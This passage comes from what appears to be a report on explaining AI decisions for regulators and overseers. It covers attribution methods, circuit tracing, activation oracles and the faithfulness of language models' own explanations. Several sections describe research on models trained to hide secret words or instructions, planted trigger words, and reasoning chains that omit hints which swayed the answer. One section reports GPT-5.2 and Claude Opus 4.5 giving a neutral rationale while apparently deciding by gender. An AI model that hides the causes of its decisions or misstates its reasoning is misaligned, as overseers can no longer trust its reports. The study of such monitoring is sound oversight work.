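The "smallest" change depends on how the analyst measures distance, for example how many pounds of income count as much as one late payment. Some changes are also impossible, such as undoing a past default. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account what each person can change. They see it as an advantage that a company can provide counterfactuals without disclosing its algorithm. But a company that picks one counterfactual from many can also leave out the one that would embarrass it. Most software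 searches for counterfactuals by trial and error. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that such software may return a change that is not the smallest.

An anchor is a rule that almost always determines the model's decision, whatever the other inputs are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed the method in *Anchors*, after their work on LIME. An anchor's precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision, and they required at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that fit the rule. Their algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds the condition that seems to raise precision most, tests the new rule on sampled cases, and stops when the samples give high confidence that the rule meets the precision target. For a model of Lending Club loans, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, for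 which the model predicted a bad loan whatever else was in the application. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule also had to include a range of loan amounts.

In the lender example, "has a past default" is an anchor for refusal with 100% precision and 50% coverage. "Has a credit line" is another, with 30% coverage. For the applicant with both, the method selects the rule with more coverage and reports only the past default. This would mislead an applicant who took it as advice, since a clean record would raise the score only to 0.7.

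Someone who wants to predict new decisions may still do better with an anchor than with a list of weights, because an anchor is a rule that states where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that judges the tone of film reviews. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might wrongly carry that over to "not very good". The anchor required both "not" and "bad", so it clearly doesn't cover "not very good". Decisions near the model's decision boundary may need longer rules that cover fewer cases. Günther and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently complex models, anchors, counterfactuals and SHAP may all convey nothing about other cases, as explained in a later section.

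### Tests of faithfulness

With real data, researchers have no correct attribution to check against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that the correct attribution depends on what the model learned, which may be a shortcut that no human would expect.

One substitute is the deletion test described earlier, which removes the top-ranked inputs. But a sentence with missing words or an image with grey patches may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. The test also favours methods that define importance by deletion, as in Chen and colleagues' loan test.

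A variant called ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with strange cases by training a new model on data without the top-ranked inputs. If those inputs mattered, accuracy should fall. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that in the original ROAR experiments many popular methods ranked inputs no better than chance, and that the best method varied by dataset. But the new model can keep its accuracy by using a correlated input, even if the original model relied on the removed one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often need explanations of models they can't access and so can't retrain.

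Another test is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers. A faithful explanation should then change, because the model has lost everything it learned. When Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some methods produced nearly the same picture as before, because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. Passing the test doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since an explanation may depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong inputs.

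Researchers can also make a known input determine a model's output and check which attribution methods identify that input. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured how much of its attribution each method assigned to that word.

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
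| Feature ablation | Removes one word at a time | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | Averages the effect of adding a word over random orders | 0.67 |
| LIME | Fits a linear formula to altered prompts | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | Fits a linear formula with Shapley weights | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the model's sensitivity on a straight path from blank text to the prompt | 0.04 |

Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so much of the gap between their scores is presumably estimation error. Integrated gradients may do badly because there is nothing meaningful halfway between a blank and a word. Ablation's perfect score calls for some caution, because a single trigger word is the easiest case for that method. If the prompt contained two trigger words, removing either one alone would change nothing, as with the salary and the guarantor. On another version of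 the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on artificial models may not carry over to real ones. It can also be hard to ensure that a model uses the planted driver. The team trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on patterned backgrounds. In one kind of network, the shape received over 90% of the attribution when the backgrounds carried no information, but only about half when they helped predict the answer. In the second case, the model had probably learned to use the background, so the attributions may have been right. Planted drivers are more clearly useful for finding software errors. One method, DeepLIFT, had an average error of 62.9 on a hand-built model because a widely used library normalised its results at the wrong stage. The error fell to zero with the correct settings.

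### How often methods disagree

An overseer who applies two explanation methods to one decision will often get two different lists of the most important inputs. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They usually took disagreement to mean that the top inputs, their order or the direction of their effects differed. One interviewee described two explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and one in which it counted against denial.

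The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the kind of data.

- Criminal records. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods agreed better on which inputs made the top five, but the data has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five share at least three.
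- News articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists.
- Photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their top-ranked regions. Two methods that score single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001, which means that their rankings were essentially unrelated.

Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient shows how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. "Gradient times input" multiplies that rate by the input's value, so an input with a value of zero always gets a score of zero. In the lender's model, x1 is 0 for people with a past default, so this method would give the past default a score of zero for the applicants it hurts. Lee and colleagues built a test for this situation, and gradient times input had an average error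 of 11.9 while the other methods had almost none.

Practitioners have no agreed way to resolve disagreements between explanations. In a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said they encountered the problem at work. Half of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and 36% had no solution. When respondents had to choose between two conflicting explanations, some preferred the one that matched their intuition, which shows that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model.

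*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, suggests that a list of the top inputs is more dependable than their order. SHAP and LIME each ranked 17 inputs, and their top tens had eight in common, compared with about six for two random lists. The order of the shared inputs matched only weakly, and LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. A refused applicant who received only the top reason could therefore get a very different one depending on the lender's software. The five largest inputs made up only 67.4% of the total SHAP attribution, and it took eight to reach 80%.

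The size of an attribution can be unstable even when the ranking of inputs is stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced exact ages with age bands. In some conditions, up to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP values but no change in their predicted class, and the rankings barely changed. If a regulator capped the attribution for age, a lender could therefore pass or fail because of how it grouped ages.

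Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that they are right. They may share a flaw, such as unrealistic samples, and a provider can also train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to do this that lets the developer control how much they disagree. An overseer is safer specifying the method, the reference and the type of averaging before the provider computes anything.

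Explanations can also differ because the models do. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) applied SHAP to models trained on the same data, using 24 datasets, and compared only models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type usually agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. SHAP may have been right about both models, because they could have reached the same yes-or-no answers through different scores, and a linear model can't represent an interaction like the one between past defaults and credit lines. If a lender replaces one model with another that makes the same decisions, the regulator needs a new explanation.

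## Simplified accounts of a model's internal workings

Surrogates and attributions relate a model's inputs to its outputs, so they can't show the steps in between. Someone with access to a neural network's parameters can record those steps as the network runs. The raw record is far too large to read, so researchers simplify it as well.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token. A single activation rarely has only one meaning. The same artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated topics, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons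 and so spread each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites this dense activity as a few active features. Each feature has its own direction d, and a weighted sum of features approximates the activations:

activations ≈ a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + a₃·d₃ + …

For any one token, nearly all of the weights a are zero. A transcoder uses features in the same way, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. It can therefore replace the layer, unlike an autoencoder that only reconstructs activations.

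The best-known use of transcoders is *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic. Its training objective is

reconstruction error + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The function tanh is 0 for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strongly active one, so the sum is roughly a count of active features. The constant c sets how quickly tanh levels off. As with a surrogate, λ sets the trade-off between fidelity and size. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained a dictionary of 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

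Researchers then have to label the features, usually by collecting passages in which a feature is active, looking at which next words it makes more likely, and writing down what these have in common. These labels are easy to get wrong. In arithmetic, researchers can test the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. This showed that a feature they had labelled "sum ends in 5" from text samples actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list every case.

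### Tracing one answer

To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues follow six steps.

1. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is a replacement model.
2. Run the prompt through it, add an error term wherever its activity differs from the original's, and hold the original's attention patterns fixed.
3. Calculate the links between active features. A link's strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, and the links into a feature add up to its input.
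4. Delete the features and links that have little influence on the output.
5. Group related features by hand and draw what remains as a diagram, called an attribution graph.
6. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and applied these steps to its answer, "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The model used a shortcut alongside this two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Deleting words from the prompt would have shown that "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model worked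 out the state first.

These checks are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, looked at the direction of the effect, and used the layer where the effect was largest. A graph implies much finer predictions, most of which remain untested.

### How much the graph leaves out

Without error terms, the replacement model often disagrees with the original. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The test excluded tokens the original got wrong and easy ones it predicted with at least 80% confidence. The reconstruction error was 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (0% would be a perfect copy).

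With the error terms added, the replacement model matches the original's output exactly on the chosen prompt. The error terms guarantee this match and nobody can interpret them, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. In one example graph, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms.

Deleting minor features from a graph loses more information. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, which falls when error terms or deleted features feed into the important parts. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one of 27 nodes scored 0.58. The paper's hand-drawn diagrams are even smaller. The researchers chose not to score them because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features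 for "this is a math problem". An overseer who receives only the final diagram therefore doesn't know how much of the behaviour it covers.

The remaining links are informative but imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph implied. They also made identical changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over subsequent layers, so a short link in a graph deserves more trust than a long chain.

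Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter and still capture only a small part of what the model does.

These graphs often fail because they don't explain the model's attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given text about visiting Aunt Sally and later completed "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed only that "Sally" had appeared earlier, not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a follow-up method that explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds these explanations to the graphs.

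Graphs also show only active features, so they can miss cases where a model answers a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. And features can be too narrow to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but make this problem worse.

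Circuit tracing can give an overseer leads on what caused a single puzzling output. It is a weak basis for approving a model, because approval depends on how the model behaves on the many prompts for which the method reveals little.

### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

A model's behavior on unusual prompts is particularly hard to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might behave differently from the original on other inputs.

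Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this directly on small language models. The first task was to complete sequences of brackets such as "([]{})", where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. There were 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep in training. Because the rule is exact, the researchers could build test sets that differed from the training data in known ways. They then simplified the attention layer that finds the matching bracket, using three methods:

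- Dimensionality reduction kept only the directions in which the layer's internal vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
- Clustering replaced each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- One-hot attention made the layer use only the highest-scoring earlier token, where the original used a weighted mix.

A version of the model reduced to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The original was about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. An overseer who studied either simplified version would have underestimated what the model could do.

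One-hot attention was misleading in the other direction. It matched the original model on every test set except the deeply nested one, where it was slightly more accurate. An overseer relying on it would have overestimated the original model's accuracy on deeply nested inputs.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed less with the originals on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest where the model had to copy something exactly from earlier in the code, such as a variable name. For repeated words, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. The models had only two or four layers,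 so the size of the gap in a large language model is unknown.

The likely cause is that methods like dimensionality reduction keep whatever accounts for most of the variation in a sample. Leaving out a feature that shifts the activations by s in a share p of inputs adds roughly p·s² to the average squared error. A feature active in 1 input in 10,000 must therefore have a squared effect 1,000 times larger to count as much as one active in 1 in 10. In the bracket models, the simplified vectors still recorded whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was enough for familiar sequences. They lost finer distinctions that the model needed for new ones.

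This matters to an overseer who worries about rare cases, such as a hidden trigger or a lender's treatment of a small group in a recession. Such behaviour may be among the first things a simplification drops, and a high average fidelity would not reveal the loss. Friedman and colleagues suggest that also fitting the simplification to unusual data could help in some cases, but an important feature may remain weakly represented.

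As with surrogates, the overseer can at least ask for an explanation that is faithful on the specific inputs that cause concern. Error terms help because a graph full of them shows that the explanation has failed. The simplified bracket models returned a different bracket without any such warning.

### Describing activations in words

Someone still has to read and label the features in a dictionary. Another group of methods uses a second language model to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), this second model starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a text question with the first model's activations inserted into the prompt. The researchers trained it on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the first model's instructions or about which words came just before the activations.

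They then tested it on models that had been separately trained to hide something. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. When the models had learned facts about invented people and the prompt contained only a person's name, the oracle recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5.

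Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating how much to trust each answer, using four oracles and the secret-word task. Listing the possible words in advance and having the oracle score each one worked best, and it also made the oracles more accurate. This method suits only an overseer who already suspects particular problems.

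*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that explains activations without needing a question. One model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, which is measured by R², as it is for a surrogate. R² reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points reduced it only slightly, which suggests that the two models were not relying on a private code.

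Descriptions of a model's internal workings can suggest causes of its behavior that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

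However, the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more often right than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved during training, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that individual statements are true.

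A describer's claims about what the model believes are harder to check than its claims about the text, and the describer may add plausible content of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) presents several experiments testing whether describers report what is in the activations.

The researchers first took factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, that earlier studies had used to test describers. Llama 3.1, an open model, answered 64% correctly both when it read the activations with a trained describer and when it saw only the original text. Ministral, another open model, answered 61% correctly with the activations and 68% with the text alone. Success on questions like these is not evidence of what the activations contain, because a describer can recover the subject of the text and answer from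 its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues then trained the target model on invented facts about invented people. The describer had not been trained on these facts, and it got none of them right. When they instead trained only the describer on the facts, it stated them correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the type of fact. A faithful describer would have scored zero, because the target had not been trained on them.

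These experiments used earlier describers and models with about eight billion parameters. Activation oracles did better on a similar test. The best open-model accuracy rose from about 5% without the special training to 14% with it, so the oracles do extract some information that the text doesn't contain. Some evidence also supports natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adjusted Claude Opus 4.6's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned testing more or less often as expected, even in evaluations where the model's own output never mentioned it.

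But an autoencoder's describer also begins as a copy of the target, so the two share much of their knowledge and many of their assumptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that its experiments can't distinguish between what comes from the activation and what the describer already assumed. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the describer to imitate summaries in which a different Claude model imagined what a language model would be thinking about a text. This may also lead the describer to invent content, and they accept that it introduces unknown biases.

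An overseer can control for some of this by giving the describer the text without the activations and disregarding anything it can still produce. The rest still needs independent confirmation, such as the faulty training data provided in the Russian case. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and a rare event in a long transcript may go undescribed.

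### Explaining a closed model with an open one

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders usually can't apply them to commercial models. For open models, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports that several groups have since built their own versions. The models that write the descriptions may also be private. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares its method with Oracle Lens, but uses a version for an open Qwen model because the original, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, is not public.

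The alternative is to study an open model in place of the closed one. In the comparison of 11 models described earlier, Chlenski and colleagues found a median agreement (r²) of 0.72 on outputs and 0.45 on the effects of deleting a sentence. Agreement on effects fell to 0.17 when they deleted single words. Repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.91 or more, so random noise was not the main reason for the lower agreement.

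For the open models, they could also compare internal measurements.

| What two open models have in common | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Attention given to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change when a sentence is deleted | 0.84 |
| Output (preference for yes over no) | 0.65 |
| Effect of the deletion on the output | 0.40 |
| How far the internal change points towards yes or no | 0.20 |

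Two models may attend to the same sentences and react about equally strongly to a deletion, yet shift towards different answers. One model's attention pattern was a particularly poor predictor of how deletions affected another model's output, typically explaining less than 1% of the variation. Matching attention patterns therefore don't support the conclusion that two models work alike.

Much of the agreement on outputs comes from telling "yes" questions from "no" questions, so Chlenski and colleagues also compared the models on each kind separately. Saying that models agree on answers and disagree on reasons would be too strong.

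| Questions compared | Agreement on outputs | Agreement on deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes is correct, and both models say so | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No is correct, and both models say so | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap narrows or disappears after accounting for the correct answer, and it reverses on questions that both models get right. Because those questions are a selected subset, Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal as a diagnostic to read alongside the overall result. Agreement on outputs does not reliably predict agreement on which sentences matter, and can lead to an overestimate or an underestimate.

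An open model is also more useful on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. How strongly Qwen favoured its own answer did not help identify the prompts on which it could be trusted.

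Outsiders can often answer this particular question by testing the closed model itself instead of a stand-in. If the model gives users the probabilities of its answers, they can delete sentences from the prompt and measure how those probabilities change.

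## Language models' own explanations of their decisions

Anyone who can use a language model can ask it why it gave an answer. This takes no access to the model's parameters, activations or probabilities, and the reply is in ordinary language that a loan officer or a patient can read and question further. But the explanation comes from the same model that made the decision, and the process that produced it may have had little to do with the process that chose the answer.

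### Reasons before and after the answer

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it generates the explanation from the question and that answer. Training makes its text resemble what people write, and people who refuse loans usually cite debts or missed payments. A model that refuses a loan can therefore produce a sensible reason of this kind, whatever led to the refusal. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers partly by lookup, but its explanation described carrying the one.

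Reasoning written before the answer can help determine it, because the model uses its earlier steps as input when it generates later ones. But the model also computes inside its layers at every token, and this computation need not appear in the text. The model may arrive at an answer early and then write steps that lead to it.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model decided. Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their chains of thought by cutting the chains short or inserting mistakes. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the degree of dependence varied substantially from task to task.

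A model's answer can have a hidden cause even when it depends entirely on the model's written reasoning. If something in the prompt biases the model towards option B, the model may write an argument for B and then choose B because of that argument.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

To test whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer, researchers need to know at least one real cause, so they add one to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models reasoning tasks with misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

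Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. The chains that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long chain is no evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could teach a model to exploit hints more often, but the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

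Young extended the test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chains of thought and judged whether they showed that the answer depended on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

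The rate also depended on the type of hint and the scoring method. Young's second method counted a chain as faithful if it contained certain keywords, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three judge models.

| Hint | Sonnet judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
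| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags in the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is probably wide because a chain of thought can name the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason. An overseer who sees only a headline rate can't tell which standard it reflects. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed since the earlier study.

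Models more often mentioned hints that involved breaking rules than hints that involved social pressure. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An overseer who reads the reasoning may therefore learn about an influence that looks improper but miss one that looks harmless and determined the decision.

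Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count by keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the answers may also have left out the hint to be brief, since nobody had asked the models to include what influenced them.

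Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because they reveal something only when a hint changes the model's answer, and this happens less often with newer models. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Even when a hint does change the answer, the test checks for only one omission, so it can't show how much useful information the rest of the explanation contains.

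### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure that information directly in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They assume that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They test this property, called simulatability, in five steps, using a second language model as the observer.

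1. The model under study reads a case, such as a patient's details, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. A predictor model sees both cases and the first answer, but no explanation. It predicts how the model under study will answer the second case.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
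5. The model under study answers the second case, and the researchers score both predictions.

The difference in accuracy between steps 4 and 3 is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

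Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. In 100 cases, the predictor makes 21 mistakes instead of 30, so the explanations have reduced its errors by 30%. This is a net figure, so the explanations may have corrected 14 wrong predictions and made five correct ones wrong.

A normalised gain of 1 means the predictor is always right once it has the explanation, 0 means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative value means the explanation makes predictions worse. The measure has the same form as Burger's skill score for surrogates, with the predictor's unaided guess as the reference.

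Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models current in late 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who quit, income and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Five predictor models made the guesses, and the researchers averaged their results.

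Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictors' accuracy. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 34.7%. The normalised gain for Claude Opus 4.5 was 28.4%. Explanations from larger Qwen models helped more than those from smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

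No explanation could reach 100% on this test, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most common answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall.

The gain also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors were right 65% to 68% of the time without explanations and gained 11 to 12 points with them, a normalised gain of about a third. The two stronger predictors started at 78% to 79% and gained about five points, a normalised gain of just under a quarter. Some of this improvement came from fewer false predictions that the model would change its answer. When the model's answer stayed the same in the second case, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4%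 with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%.

### Explanations that mislead

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some make them worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The explanation may not always be to blame, because these figures include any cases that the predictors would have got wrong without it.

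In Moral Machines, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved, although its stated principle implied continuing straight again. The men died in both versions, which suggests that the model decided by gender and not by the neutral rule in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

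This result was not typical, though it would worry a regulator looking for discrimination. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task, and are less likely to be hiding social bias.

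The type of decision mattered more. The average normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on Moral Machines. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on Moral Machines was −30.4%, so its explanations made the predictors' errors almost a third more frequent. An overseer should therefore ask for results on the kind of decision at issue, because a good average over several tasks may include one where the explanations make predictions less accurate.

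### Comparison with other models' explanations

A sensible-sounding explanation might help a predictor even if whoever wrote it knew nothing about the model's inner workings. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family, and predictors from outside both families.

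| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than outside models' explanations in every model family, even when the outside models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Gemma 3 models had an advantage even though they don't write any reasoning before answering, so their advantage can't come from written reasoning that the outside model can't see.

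The advantage is small, however. Explanations from another model, which had only the question and the answer, provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, probably because different language models tend to weigh such cases in similar ways. An overseer most needs a model's own account when the model decides in an unusual way, because another model's explanation is likely to miss it.

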